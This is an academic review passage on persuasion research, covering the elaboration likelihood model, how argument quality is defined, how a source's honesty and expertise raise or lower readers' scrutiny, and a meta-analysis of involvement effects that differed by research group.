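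A later study by Petty and Cacioppo makes that explanation less likely. They varied the number and quality of arguments separately and found that number alone could persuade uninvolved people, while involved people were influenced more by quality than by number. In Chaiken's experiment, only the involved students clearly responded to the longer list. If people who count arguments are mostly uninvolved, those students were probably responding to what the extra arguments said.

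### The razor advertisement

Petty and Cacioppo first tried the idea on advertising in 1980, using shampoo advertisements with more or less attractive endorsers. As predicted, argument quality had more effect on people who expected the shampoo to be sold near them, but the endorsers' looks affected both groups equally. They concluded afterwards that the endorsers' hair might have been evidence of what the shampoo could do.

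For the 1983 study, Petty and colleagues therefore looked for endorsers whose appeal was unrelated to the product. They invented a disposable razor called Edge and had it endorsed either by two famous athletes, a golfer and a tennis player, or by middle-aged residents of Bakersfield, California. In a preliminary test, most people considered the endorsers' fame irrelevant to a razor's quality.

The 160 students looked at their own pace through a booklet of twelve advertisements, whose cover promised a free gift. The high-involvement groups would choose a brand of disposable razor as their gift, and they read that Edge would soon be on trial sale in their own city. The low-involvement groups would choose a brand of toothpaste, and they read that Edge was on trial only on the East Coast.

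The strong advertisement called the razor "scientifically designed". It promised a coating that prevented nicks and rust, a handle that would not slip, and twice as many close shaves as the nearest competitor. The weak one called it "designed for beauty" and mentioned that it floated, came in various colours and gave no more nicks than its competition. It also said the razor "can only be used once but will be memorable". The table shows average attitudes on a scale from −4 to +4, with twenty students assigned to each group.

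| Endorsers and arguments | Choosing a razor | Choosing toothpaste |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes, strong arguments | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| Athletes, weak arguments | −1.36 | 1.21 |
| Bakersfield residents, strong arguments | 1.98 | 0.96 |
| Bakersfield residents, weak arguments | −1.10 | −0.12 |

The athletes raised attitudes by an average of 1.11 points among students who would choose a toothpaste, but lowered them by 0.22 among those who would choose a razor, a difference that chance could easily explain. Attitudes were more favorable after strong arguments than after weak ones, by 0.86 points in the toothpaste group and 3.12 in the razor group. Compared with the exam experiment, the interaction between involvement and argument quality was much clearer (F = 18.47), and the interaction between involvement and endorser was somewhat clearer (F = 5.94). Advertising researchers later repeated the study.

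The arguments still significantly affected students who were choosing toothpaste. These students had little reason to care about razors, yet they noticed that one advertisement promised close shaves and the other a choice of colours. This fits the model's claim that involvement changes the relative weight of arguments and cues, and it counts against the idea that uninterested people take in only the endorser.

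When the arguments were strong, involved students liked the razor more than uninvolved students did. They liked it less on average, 0.31 compared with 0.99, because of the weak advertisement. These results are also evidence against an older view, from the social judgement theory of Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues, that involved people are harder to persuade.

An anonymous reviewer of the 1983 paper suggested that students who concentrated on the razor's qualities might have had no attention left for the endorsers. Petty and colleagues replied that the students could spend as long as they liked on each page. Involved students also recognised and liked the athletes at least as much as the others did. They noticed the endorsers, but liking them didn't improve their opinion of the razor.

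The argument-quality gap is the only sign in this study that involved students scrutinized the advertisement more. Petty and colleagues also asked everyone to list the thoughts they had while looking at it, but students listed only 1.18 thoughts about the product on average, and neither involvement nor any other factor affected the number. Students recalled an average of 1.75 of the five claims, again with no difference between groups. The researchers reasonably blamed the delay, since students listed their thoughts after seeing all twelve advertisements.

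The experiment measured students' intentions to buy the razor, but not actual purchases. Strong arguments raised their stated likelihood of buying it from 1.68 to 2.23 on a four-point scale, while the athletes had no detectable effect. Attitudes correlated more strongly with buying intentions among involved students (.59) than among less involved students (.36), as the model predicts for attitudes formed by weighing arguments, but the difference between the correlations fell just short of statistical significance.

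The razor study is indirect evidence about experts. Students liked the athletes more than the Bakersfield residents, but neither group had any special knowledge of razors. Under the model, a source's expertise should affect scrutiny mainly at moderate involvement. The razor study and the exam experiment compared only high and low involvement, so neither was well suited to detect that effect.

### When the arguments are ambiguous

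Involved students in the exam and razor experiments took almost no notice of the source, but the arguments they received were clearly good or clearly bad. In the answering-machine experiment in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994), careful readers interpreted the ambiguous description more favourably when it came from *Consumer Reports* than when it came from Kmart.

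The source affected these careful readers' attitudes partly by changing their thoughts about the machine. Researchers test this by checking whether the source changed the balance of favourable and unfavourable thoughts, and then whether that balance accounts for the difference in attitudes. The first step is a fair experimental comparison because researchers assign the sources at random. The second is a correlation. A reader who has already accepted the magazine's verdict may write down favourable thoughts to match it, so the analysis probably somewhat overstates the role of careful thinking.

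Even so, the result limits what the exam experiment can show about how far experts sway people who are paying attention. The gap of 0.12 between the commission and the high-school class applies only to messages with obvious merits or obvious faults. Many real reports mix sound points with doubtful ones, and an expert's name can then influence even people who are trying to check the arguments.

The experiments also produced different results for clear arguments. Chaiken and Maheswaran found that a credible source still made strong arguments somewhat more persuasive to careful readers. In the Missouri experiment, the commission's strong report scored only 0.03 higher than the high-school class's. One possible reason is that readers could doubt Kmart's honesty, whereas the high-school class had nothing to sell.

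### What makes an argument strong

Most of these findings depend on labeling arguments "strong" or "weak" based on a pretest group's thoughts about them. O'Keefe's charge of circularity was about what follows from those labels. A separate dispute is about how the two sets of arguments differ, which determines what we can infer about a reader from a large argument-quality gap.

Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, argued that the term "argument quality" mixes how well a message supports a claimed outcome with how desirable that outcome is. They drew on Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, who held that a belief about an outcome contributes to an attitude according to the outcome's perceived probability multiplied by its value. In an invented example, a student gives higher starting salaries a value of +3. If the evidence makes the student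 80 percent sure that the exam will lead to a higher salary, the belief adds 2.4 to their attitude. Weaker evidence that leaves the student only 20 percent sure adds 0.6. Greater anxiety, with a value of −2 and a probability of 80 percent, subtracts 1.6.

Poor support can therefore shrink an argument's contribution towards zero, but only an unwelcome outcome can turn it negative. This helps explain how desirability came to dominate the materials. A researcher who pretests arguments and keeps those that draw mostly objections will tend to pick ones that promise something people do not want.

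In *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020) examined weak arguments from published studies. In some, the benefit was less attractive than in the strong version. In others, the outcome was irrelevant to the participants or was one they would want to avoid. A "weak argument" of this last kind, such as the claim that a comprehensive exam would make students more anxious, is an argument against the proposal.

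Involvement could also have widened the argument-quality gap in the exam experiment because the outcomes mattered more to the students, even if they gave the evidence no extra thought. Students who expected the exam next year would get the higher salaries or the anxiety themselves, whereas an exam ten years away would affect only strangers. The razor experiment has the same problem, since its arguments promised nicks or close shaves to students who were about to choose a razor. Chaiken's reading times avoid this problem because they show extra effort without relying on the gap.

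Dutch researchers have tried to separate the desirability of the promised outcomes from the strength of the support for them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, the study in which two judges assessed the exam arguments, also included an experiment with 60 students at the University of Nijmegen. Every version of the message promised that a new oral exam would bring higher grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries, so the outcomes were equally desirable and only the support varied. In the weak version, the university where grades had risen had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials, the evidence for better teaching came from a teacher, and the evidence on salaries came from a single hotel and catering school.

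These flaws had no detectable effect on attitudes, whether the exam was coming to Nijmegen next year or to another university in ten years. With fifteen readers in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The thoughts the students listed are more informative, because only 2 of 302 mentioned a flaw in the evidence, although half of the students had read the version with flaws and the researchers had checked in pilot tests that people could see them.

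In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken separately varied involvement, the desirability of the promised outcomes and the quality of the support in one experiment. Texts that promised more desirable outcomes were more persuasive, but better support made no difference. Involvement changed neither result. The researchers suggest that readers notice an unattractive outcome more easily than weak support.

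The more serious problem for the elaboration likelihood model is that involvement had no effect, since the model predicts that involved readers respond more to the quality of the arguments. If people notice an attractive outcome with hardly any thought, the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments is a poor measure of scrutiny when the arguments differ only in how desirable their outcomes are. It would also be hard to explain why the gap more than tripled with involvement in both the exam and the razor studies. Those studies used arguments that differed in several ways at once, and the Dutch texts may have given readers less of a stake, so the conflict is unresolved.

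O'Keefe observed in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* that the strong arguments in the traditional materials, though vaguely defined, are still better by ordinary standards, with more relevant evidence and less self-interested sources. The two judges later confirmed this with their checklist. O'Keefe found research on the central route encouraging because it suggests that good arguments sometimes persuade people. The Dutch results are a reason for caution, since readers may prefer the better-supported message only because it also promises more desirable outcomes.

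People can notice poor support for a claim when asked to look for it. Schellens, Šorm and colleagues interviewed people without training in argumentation about why one argument was stronger than another, and then had them rank a list. Their reasons included general criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday reasoning. Such an interview sets the arguments side by side, which makes missing evidence easier to spot. Participants in a persuasion experiment usually see only one version and are not told to compare it with anything.

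Several researchers have proposed criteria for argument strength that do not depend on how a pretest group reacts. The Nijmegen researchers used a checklist with different questions for different types of argument. Areni (2003), in *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion*, sought a better definition in the structure and grammar of arguments. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, objects that a pretest can show only that a certain group found an argument strong, not that they were right to. She proposes measuring an argument's strength by how much it ought to change a person's belief.

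Her standard comes from Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Hahn calls evidence diagnostic when this ratio is far from 1. A reader might start at even odds on the claim that comprehensive exams raise achievement. People with exam certificates and good jobs would exist whether or not exams help, so the story of the author's friend might have a ratio of 1.1, which moves the reader from 50 to about 52 percent. The difference between grades at Duke University and grades elsewhere might be four times as likely if exams work as if they don't, which moves the reader to 80 percent. If the university had introduced tutorials at the same time as the exams,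 grades might have risen anyway, so the ratio might drop to 1.5 and the reader's confidence to 60 percent. These invented numbers show why the tutorials would weaken the evidence, which a list of favourable and unfavourable thoughts does not show.

A reader cannot use the rule to determine whether the Duke study took place, and two readers with different background beliefs can reasonably arrive at different ratios. The rule also does not measure how much anyone wants higher grades. It applies to the half of argument quality that readers in the Dutch experiments seemed to miss. To test whether an expert's name stops people from checking evidence, researchers would need messages that promise the same outcome and differ only in how diagnostic the evidence is. They would also need readers who can detect that difference when the source is unknown, and most of the students in Nijmegen did not detect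 it.

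## Experiments that measure scrutiny: when credible sources lower it and when they raise it

People may accept an expert's conclusion without checking it even when the expert isn't the reason they didn't check. For example, a student who will never sit the comprehensive exam may ignore the report's arguments whoever wrote it, but agree if the author is a professor and not if the author is a high-school class. The professor reduces checking only if the student ignores arguments they would have weighed had the class written the report.

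A credible source can reduce scrutiny of a message without making readers agree with it, and the reverse can also happen. A reader may skim a professor's report supporting exams because it is presumably sound, and still reject its conclusion because they hate exams. Removing the professor's name should make people read more closely if the name was stopping them from weighing the arguments. If they were never going to read the arguments, removing it only takes away their one basis for judging the conclusion.

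The Missouri experiment is good evidence that people can accept a message without checking its arguments, since the commission's name swayed students who had no stake in the exam and responded little to the arguments. To show that an expert source reduces checking, researchers have to find that argument quality affects persuasion less when the source is expert than when it is less expert. Among those students, the effect of argument quality was indeed smaller for the commission, but chance could have produced the difference.

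A rough formula shows how hard such a difference is to detect:

standard error of the difference between two gaps ≈ 2 × s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation of attitudes within each of the four groups, and n is the number of people per group. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to pass the 5 percent threshold. With eighteen people per group, as in Missouri, the expert's name would have to change the gap by almost one standard deviation, while with seventy-two, just under half a standard deviation is enough.

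### Honest sources and readers who dislike effort

The clearest evidence of reduced scrutiny concerns a source's honesty rather than its expertise. In *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, Priester and Petty (1995) first found that honesty was the source characteristic people most associated with an accurate message. They reasoned that people who prefer not to think hard will not scrutinize a message if they can assume the source is telling the truth.

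They tested this in three experiments, using two ways of making a source seem honest. They told participants how honest the source had been in the past, or they had the source take an unexpected position. The second method draws on work by Alice Eagly, Shelly Chaiken and Wendy Wood on how people explain a speaker's choice of position. A politician who calls for stricter environmental laws in front of environmentalists may only want their votes. One who says the same to factory owners risks losing votes, so listeners infer that the politician believes it.

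The effect of a source's apparent honesty depended on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. John Cacioppo and Petty developed a questionnaire to measure it, and researchers often divide participants into high and low scorers at the middle score. In all three experiments, low scorers' attitudes depended less on scrutiny of the message when the source seemed honest. High scorers scrutinised the message equally however honest the source seemed.

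The agreement between the two methods is reassuring because an unexpected position might affect readers in other ways, such as by surprising them, but there is no obvious reason why information about a person's past honesty would. The difference by need for cognition also fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which a source can change how much people think only if nothing else has already determined it. People who enjoy thinking will examine the arguments regardless of the source.

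Priester and Petty reported a similar effect in two advertising studies in 2003. People thought more about product information when the endorser's honesty was in doubt, and formed stronger attitudes as a result. When an advertiser hires a widely trusted endorser, people may therefore approve of the product after less thought than they would have given it with a less trusted endorser.

Honesty, however, means only that a source believes what it says. Someone who stops checking because a source is honest also assumes that the source knows the subject. These studies therefore support the idea that trust can replace scrutiny, but they do not show that expertise has the same effect.

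### When a source takes an unexpected position

People usually think harder when something surprises them. In 1994 Baker and Petty found that people expect most others to share their opinion, and that they scrutinise a message more closely when they learn that a majority disagrees with them or that only a minority agrees. A politician who argues against their own interest is also surprising, so it is puzzling that such speakers had received less scrutiny.

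Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, noticed that the unexpected speakers in earlier studies had always argued against their own personal interest, which also gave people a reason to trust them more. To separate surprise from trust, they used a writer who argued against his group's interest. Such a writer may seem unselfish or disloyal, so readers have no clear reason to trust him more.

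They first checked these assumptions with 66 students at Ohio State University, who read the opening of a letter about a scholarship at the University of Iowa. The writer, Bill Johnston, was Black, and his parents had not attended that university. In some versions, he recommended either himself or another finalist, David Matthews. In others, he recommended giving the scholarships either to minority students or to the children of alumni. The opening contained no supporting arguments, so the students were reacting only to his position.

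On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated Johnston's trustworthiness 1.86 if he recommended Matthews and 0.83 if he recommended himself. They rated it 0.87 if he supported the children of alumni over minority students and 1.36 if he supported minority students, a difference that chance could explain. Both unexpected positions surprised the students. When they explained why he had written the letter, 30.3 percent of those who read about individuals mentioned selfishness or selflessness, but nobody who read about groups did.

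A follow-up with 48 participants checked whether any writer who favoured the children of alumni would seem surprising. Half read about a Black student whose parents were not alumni, and half about a White student whose parents were. Each writer seemed more surprising when he supported the other group, but no more trustworthy.

In the main experiment, which measured scrutiny, 288 participants read a newspaper article by one of these two kinds of student. It proposed that members of one group should study free of charge at Iowa in return for joining a two-year university service programme. In the strong version, the university would use the savings to recruit outstanding professors; in the weak version, it would buy paint, mowing machinery and shrubs. The participants were students in Ohio, whom the proposal would not affect, so they had little reason to read carefully. The table shows their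 average attitudes on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Readers and writer's position | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readers, expected position | 5.04 | 4.83 | 0.21 |
| All readers, unexpected position | 5.94 | 4.65 | 1.29 |
| Low need for cognition, expected | 5.00 | 5.35 | −0.35 |
| Low need for cognition, unexpected | 6.07 | 4.45 | 1.62 |
| High need for cognition, expected | 5.08 | 4.32 | 0.76 |
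| High need for cognition, unexpected | 5.80 | 4.84 | 0.96 |

Across all readers, the unexpected position widened the gap by 1.08 points (F = 5.79). Given how much attitudes varied within each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2 points, so the direction is more certain than the size. Almost all of the change came from people low in need for cognition. The evidence for that difference is weaker, since the test of whether the effect depended on need for cognition fell almost exactly at the 5 percent threshold (F = 3.86), but it matches the pattern Priester and Petty found for honesty.

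The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Petty and colleagues measured surprise and trust in one set of participants and scrutiny in another, so they could not test whether the most surprised readers were also the most careful. They acknowledged this, and also that they had never compared self-interest and group interest in the same experiment on scrutiny. Their claim that trust outweighs surprise when a speaker sacrifices a personal interest therefore rests on a comparison between separate studies.

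The experiment also fits the elaboration likelihood model poorly. Petty and colleagues expected low scrutiny because the proposal did not concern the participants, and under the model, a source should act as a cue when scrutiny is low. Instead, the writer's position changed how closely people read. Arguing that scrutiny must therefore have been moderate would be circular, because nobody measured it separately.

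### Expertise as a reason to read

Several researchers have found that a source's expertise can increase scrutiny, even though a source's honesty seems to make checking less necessary. Heesacker, Petty and Cacioppo (1983) again used the comprehensive exam as their topic. They attributed the report either to Dr John Samuels, an imaginary professor of education at Princeton, or to an imaginary student in a high-school journalism class, also named John Samuels.

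Heesacker and colleagues studied field-dependent people, whose perception of an object is strongly affected by its surroundings. According to Tobin and Raymundo (2009), in *Persuasion by Causal Arguments*, such people typically put little effort into processing messages. Attributing a message to a professor prompted them to think about it, and strong arguments then persuaded them more than weak ones did. Heesacker and colleagues suggested that the expert source made these people more confident that the message would be accurate, and so more willing to spend effort on it.

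Under Chaiken's sufficiency principle, the same confidence would let readers stop evaluating the message sooner. Both accounts can be right if readers want different things. A reader who only wants to know whether the exams are a good idea can rely on the professor's expertise. One who wants to know why they might help has to read the report, and will learn more from it if the author knows the subject.

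In one study of advertising, a credible source raised scrutiny. Moore, Hausknecht and Thamodaran (1986) had either a Princeton professor of mathematics or a high-school student from New Jersey describe a new calculator. When the description was moderately fast, so that people could follow it only with some effort, argument quality influenced their attitudes more if the speaker was the professor. People seem to have been more willing to make the effort when they expected the speaker to be worth listening to.

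### What kind of expert?

Tobin and Raymundo asked whether a source's knowledge of a field is enough to make readers study the source's causal arguments, which explain why something would happen rather than giving evidence that it does. For example, an opponent of casinos could argue that casinos attract people who can least afford them because gambling offers a way out of financial trouble. A non-causal argument would instead report that low-income people make up 78 percent of the crowd at the slot machines. Someone can know a great deal about gambling without being good at explaining its causes, so readers might want evidence of both knowledge and this skill before they study an explanation.

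In the first experiment, students at the University of Houston read an essay against extending the spring break from one week to two. The author was always Dr Jason Phillips, a social scientist with 25 years of research, forty articles and five books. Half the students read that he was very good at identifying underlying causes, while the other half read that he was not and that people often doubted his understanding of human behaviour. In the strong version of the essay, a longer break led to unhappiness, stress and lower grades. In the weak version, it led to oversleeping, less efficient reading and fewer chances to check e-mail.

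Tobin and Raymundo excluded 14 students, half of them for spending less than six seconds on the description of the author, and analyzed the remaining 97. On a seven-point scale, students who read about the good explainer opposed the longer break more after strong arguments (4.00) than after weak ones (3.04). Those who read about the poor explainer showed no reliable difference.

The two gaps differed significantly (F = 4.39), but this result calls for caution. Tobin and Raymundo used a one-sided test for the good explainer's gap, which would have missed the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. For the poor explainer, the weak arguments did slightly better than the strong ones, which increased the difference between the gaps. The study also compared an expert whom others praised with one whom they doubted, so the criticism may have lowered readers' scrutiny, rather than expertise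 raising it.

The arguments have the weakness that Areni and Lutz identified in earlier materials. The strong and weak versions differed in how bad the consequences were, and every version included an explanation. Students rated the consequences −2.00 in the strong version and −0.34 in the weak one, on a scale that went down to −3. The gap is therefore uncertain evidence that anyone examined the explanations.

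The second experiment, with 175 students in the analysis, also varied the author's field. He was either a social scientist or a dental technician who hoped to send his children to university. Students first unscrambled sentences such as "They knew her motives" or "They doubt her motives" in a task that seemed unrelated. The sentences were meant to make students feel, without noticing, that other people do or do not understand why things happen. The essay contained either causal or non-causal arguments.

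Field expertise alone did not reliably raise scrutiny. Strong and weak arguments had clearly different effects only when students had unscrambled the confident sentences and then read a social scientist's causal arguments. These students averaged 5.89 after strong arguments and 3.71 after weak ones. When the social scientist's arguments were non-causal, students who had unscrambled the same sentences averaged 4.22 after strong arguments and 4.11 after weak ones.

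The thoughts that students listed supported this interpretation, since strong arguments produced more favourable thoughts, which predicted attitudes. But the large gap comes from about 22 people, and the conclusion depends on an interaction among four factors across sixteen groups (F = 4.09). The sentence task also raises doubt, because other researchers failed to replicate a well-known finding that used the same technique. The experiment is therefore only tentative evidence that readers care about an expert's field.

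### Experts who agree and experts who disagree

The Houston students read an argument against a longer break, which most students wanted. In a pilot survey, median support for one was 5 out of 6. The Houston students might have read the expert's case closely because they hoped to find flaws in it.

Tobin and Raymundo rejected this explanation, partly because final-year students, who would not benefit from the longer break, showed the same pattern. But that group had only 26 people in the first experiment. People can also want to defend an opinion even when they have nothing to gain from it.

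In *Source Expertise and Persuasion*, Clark, Wegener and colleagues (2012) proposed that the effect of expertise on scrutiny depends on the reader's existing opinion. A student who opposes the comprehensive exam can expect a serious challenge from a professor who supports it, and so has a reason to examine the professor's arguments. A high-school class that supports it poses less of a threat. A student who favours the exam has more reason to check what the class wrote, because the class may make the case badly, while the professor will probably make it well.

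In two studies by Clark and colleagues, as predicted, expert sources increased scrutiny of messages that contradicted people's opinions and reduced scrutiny of messages that agreed with them, compared with non-expert sources. The researchers also measured how strong participants expected the opposition or support to be, and these expectations accounted for the effect of expertise. This last finding is correlational, because the researchers assigned the sources but not the expectations.

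*Source entitativity and the processing of persuasive messages*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, contains six studies with a similar pattern. Three varied entitativity, or how much a group seems like a single unit rather than a loose collection of people. The other three varied how effective an individual speaker seemed at getting things done. When people opposed a proposal, they scrutinized the message more if its source seemed effective, since that source might bring the proposal about. When they agreed with it, they scrutinized the message more if the source seemed ineffective and might fail to deliver. These studies concern power to act rather than knowledge, but they make it less likely that the pattern depends on how one pair of experiments described an expert.

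Averaging over all readers could easily hide these effects. If half of an audience supports the exam and half opposes it, the professor's name may raise scrutiny in one half and lower it in the other, and the overall gap will barely change. Experiments where nearly everyone disagrees with the message will tend to find that experts raise scrutiny. This may explain some of the earlier results, though probably not those of the calculator study, since people seldom have an opinion to defend about a new calculator.

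The pattern also means that people check an expert's message relatively little when it matches what they already believe. They may not change their minds at all, so a study that measured only persuasion would find no effect. But they could still become more attached to a bad argument or miss where the expert went wrong.

### Sources with mixed qualities

Readers usually learn more than one thing about a source. Ziegler, Diehl and Ruther (2002), in *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion*, argued that most researchers had varied only one characteristic at a time and so had not seen how characteristics combine. They varied likability, expertise and argument quality in their first experiment, and replaced likability with honesty in their second.

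They predicted that people would read more closely when a source combined unexpected characteristics, such as an expert whom nobody likes, than when the combination was expected. Both experiments supported this. Argument quality affected attitudes and the favourability of people's thoughts when the combination was unexpected, but had no detectable effect on either when it was expected, as with an honest expert or a dishonest non-expert.

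It follows that expertise lowers scrutiny when the source seems honest, because the description of the source is then consistent, and raises it when the source seems dishonest. A company scientist who defends the company's product might therefore get closer attention than a salesperson who makes the same claims.

The same pattern limits Priester and Petty's finding that honesty lowers scrutiny to expert sources. An honest non-expert should get more scrutiny than a dishonest one, because honesty without expertise is a mixed combination. The studies could be reconciled if people relax for an honest source only when they also consider it competent, since an honest source that doesn't know the subject can still be wrong. Ziegler and colleagues instead explained their results by surprise. Both explanations lead to the same prediction for an honest non-expert, but they differ for a dishonest non-expert,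 who gives people no reason to relax but isn't surprising either. Argument quality had no detectable effect when the source was a dishonest non-expert, which favours surprise, although people may have dismissed such a source as not worth reading.

Karmarkar and Tormala later applied the idea of surprise to how sure a source sounds, using experts who express doubt.

### Learning about the source afterwards

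An expert's name can also widen the gap by making people more confident in their existing thoughts, without any closer reading. In *Multiple Roles for Source Credibility Under High Elaboration*, Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2007) tested when this happens. Participants thought carefully about a message and learned about its source either before or after it.

A credible source made people's thoughts more favourable if they learned about the source before the message. If they learned about it afterwards, the source's credibility affected how confident they were in the thoughts they had already formed.

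The source could not have changed how much participants read in the second case, because they had finished the message before they heard about the source. If researchers name the source only at the end and find a wider gap, they should consider confidence as an explanation before concluding that the source increased scrutiny. This explanation is less likely for the Ohio and Houston experiments, where participants learned about the writer first. Naming the source first can also bias people's thoughts, but this tends to raise agreement with both strong and weak arguments, so it would not normally widen the gap.

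Thought-listing cannot fully measure scrutiny, because people who read more closely may list better thoughts without listing more of them. Reading times would be a useful further check.

### How firm the evidence is

The table sets out what happens to scrutiny when the source is more credible, other things being equal.

| Situation | Effect on scrutiny | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The source seems honest, and the reader dislikes effortful thinking | Lower | Fairly strong, with several experiments and more than one way of varying honesty |
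| The source is an expert who agrees with the reader | Lower | Moderate, with two direct studies and related work on effective sources |
| The source is an expert who disagrees with the reader | Higher | Moderate, with the same support and a good fit with some older studies |
| The source is an expert but seems dishonest or unlikable | Higher | Moderate, with two experiments |
| The message takes effort, and the expert seems likely to repay it | Higher | Suggestive, since the samples are small or the readers are of one particular type |
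| The reader is already determined to weigh the arguments | Little change | Moderate, since it recurs in studies of need for cognition |

Expertise and honesty should therefore be treated separately. The best evidence for reduced scrutiny involves honesty, and it cannot be assumed to apply to a source that people consider knowledgeable but do not especially trust. A single rating of "credibility" could hide opposite effects of expertise and honesty.

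Most of these conclusions also depend on who is reading. In the Ohio experiment, people low in need for cognition accounted for almost all of the change, and the work on field dependence also concerned people who usually put little effort into messages. Scrutiny may be unusually easy to raise or lower in students who read short essays about campus policy for course credit, because they have time to read but little reason to. It may be much harder to change in someone who has to act on the advice or has many other messages to get through.

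None of these experiments varied honesty, expertise and the reader's own opinion together, so predictions are clearest where the findings agree. Readers will probably scrutinize a message least when it comes from an honest expert who confirms what they already think. When an honest expert contradicts them, the findings on honesty suggest less scrutiny, but the findings on disagreement suggest more.

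## Pooled analyses and repeat experiments

Many of the experiments on sources had only about twenty people in each group, so chance could have made their results too large, too small or wrong. Researchers can get more reliable estimates by combining many studies in a meta-analysis or by repeating an experiment, preferably with more people.

Because studies use different attitude scales, meta-analysts convert each result to a common unit, usually d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose the exam gets an average rating of 6.5 from people who read the Princeton professor's report and 5.5 from people who read the high-school class's report. If the standard deviation is 2, d is 0.5. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Analysts then average the results, giving more weight to the more precise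 ones. Averaging reduces the influence of chance, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if researchers published their successes and not their failures.

### Three kinds of involvement

Researchers who followed Muzafer Sherif had found that involved people are hard to persuade, while Petty and Cacioppo found that whether they are persuaded depends on the arguments. Johnson and Eagly suspected that the two groups were using "involvement" to mean different things. For *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (1989), they collected 38 studies comparing more and less involved people and sorted them by what was at stake.

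In studies of value-relevant involvement, the issue touched on people's lasting values, as abortion or arms control might. In studies of outcome-relevant involvement, it affected something people hoped to achieve fairly soon, such as getting a degree without an extra exam. In studies of impression-relevant involvement, people expected others to judge their opinion. Chaiken's Massachusetts experiment belongs in this group because her involved students expected to discuss the topic later.

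The table shows the average effect of involvement on persuasion, in units of d. A positive number means involved people were more persuaded than uninvolved people.

| Kind of involvement | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant (15 studies) | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Outcome-relevant (20 studies) | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Impression-relevant (5 studies) | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

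Two studies varied two kinds of involvement, so each is counted twice. The average for outcome-relevant involvement is only 0.02 because two opposite effects nearly cancel out, as Petty and Cacioppo would predict. People whose values were at stake resisted persuasion whichever arguments they received. Too few studies varied impression-relevant involvement to support a firm conclusion about it.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how involvement changes the argument-quality gap:

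change in the gap = effect of involvement with strong arguments − effect of involvement with weak arguments

For outcome-relevant involvement, the difference is 0.31 − (−0.26), or 0.57, so a personal stake widened the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments by more than half a standard deviation. For value-relevant involvement, the difference is −0.28 − (−0.58), or 0.30. People defending their values were harder to persuade than uninvolved people, but they still seem to have responded somewhat more to argument quality.

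The second estimate is less secure than the first. In the research on values, the strong and weak arguments came from different studies, and Johnson and Eagly classified them afterwards using ratings by 182 students. On a scale from 1 to 15, the "weak" arguments in the values studies averaged 7.93, compared with 6.86 in the studies of outcomes, so the two sets were not equally weak.

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 that one theory can cover both kinds of involvement. They argued that either kind makes people think more, but that people whose values are at stake tend to think in a biased way. The wider gap fits this account, since people who ignored the message would have responded less to its arguments. Johnson and Eagly agreed that people who defend their values must be thinking with relatively closed minds, but they considered a value a different kind of motive, not just a very large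 personal stake.

The existing studies could not settle the dispute. People in the studies of values usually knew more about the issue, and most of the messages were about social policy. The studies of outcomes mainly used campus proposals that students had hardly thought about. The two kinds of study can also be hard to tell apart. Johnson and Eagly counted a study of a rise in tuition fees at the University of California under values because students had recently marched on the state capitol over the issue, although a rise would also have cost those students money.

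Johnson and Eagly also warned against generalising from the studies of outcomes. Sixteen of the twenty used campus issues, and eleven of those sixteen used comprehensive exams. Only one used a question of social policy. They suspected that a personal stake might affect only people forming a new opinion, and that existing convictions would overwhelm its effects on a familiar and divisive issue.

### Results that depended on the research group

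Johnson and Eagly noticed that, among the studies of outcomes, the predicted results came mostly from Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues. They therefore divided these studies into two groups and, for convenience, called one "Ohio State researchers", after the university where Petty and Cacioppo had trained. This group included work done elsewhere, such as the Missouri exam experiment. They added one study by Leippe and Elkin to this group because Leippe had also earned his doctorate at Ohio State at about the same time.

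| Research group | Effect of involvement, strong arguments | Effect of involvement, weak arguments | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State researchers | 0.56 | −0.58 | 1.14 |
| Other researchers | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

In studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their associates, a personal stake widened the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments by more than a full standard deviation. In other researchers' studies, it barely changed the gap, and neither of the two underlying effects differed reliably from zero. Moving Leippe and Elkin's study to the other group, or leaving it out, made essentially no difference to these results.

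Johnson and Eagly tried to find out why the Ohio State researchers' results differed from those of other researchers. The quality of the arguments could not explain it, because students' ratings showed no larger gap between strong and weak arguments in the Ohio State studies. Nor could the familiarity of the topics. The Ohio State researchers may have been better at making students feel that a proposal would affect them, but Johnson and Eagly could not test this because 40 percent of the studies lacked a suitable check on whether involvement had changed. They also raised the possibility that researchers committed to the theory had left weaker results unpublished, while others were willing to report them.

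Petty and his colleagues had already defended the theory in 1987, arguing that researchers who failed to repeat its results had changed or left out important features of the original experiments. This is plausible, since it takes skill to write arguments that readers will find weak and to convince students that they have a stake in the issue. But the team with the most practice at this often also has the most reason to put a failed experiment aside, and the pooled figures cannot separate the effect of skill from that of selective reporting.

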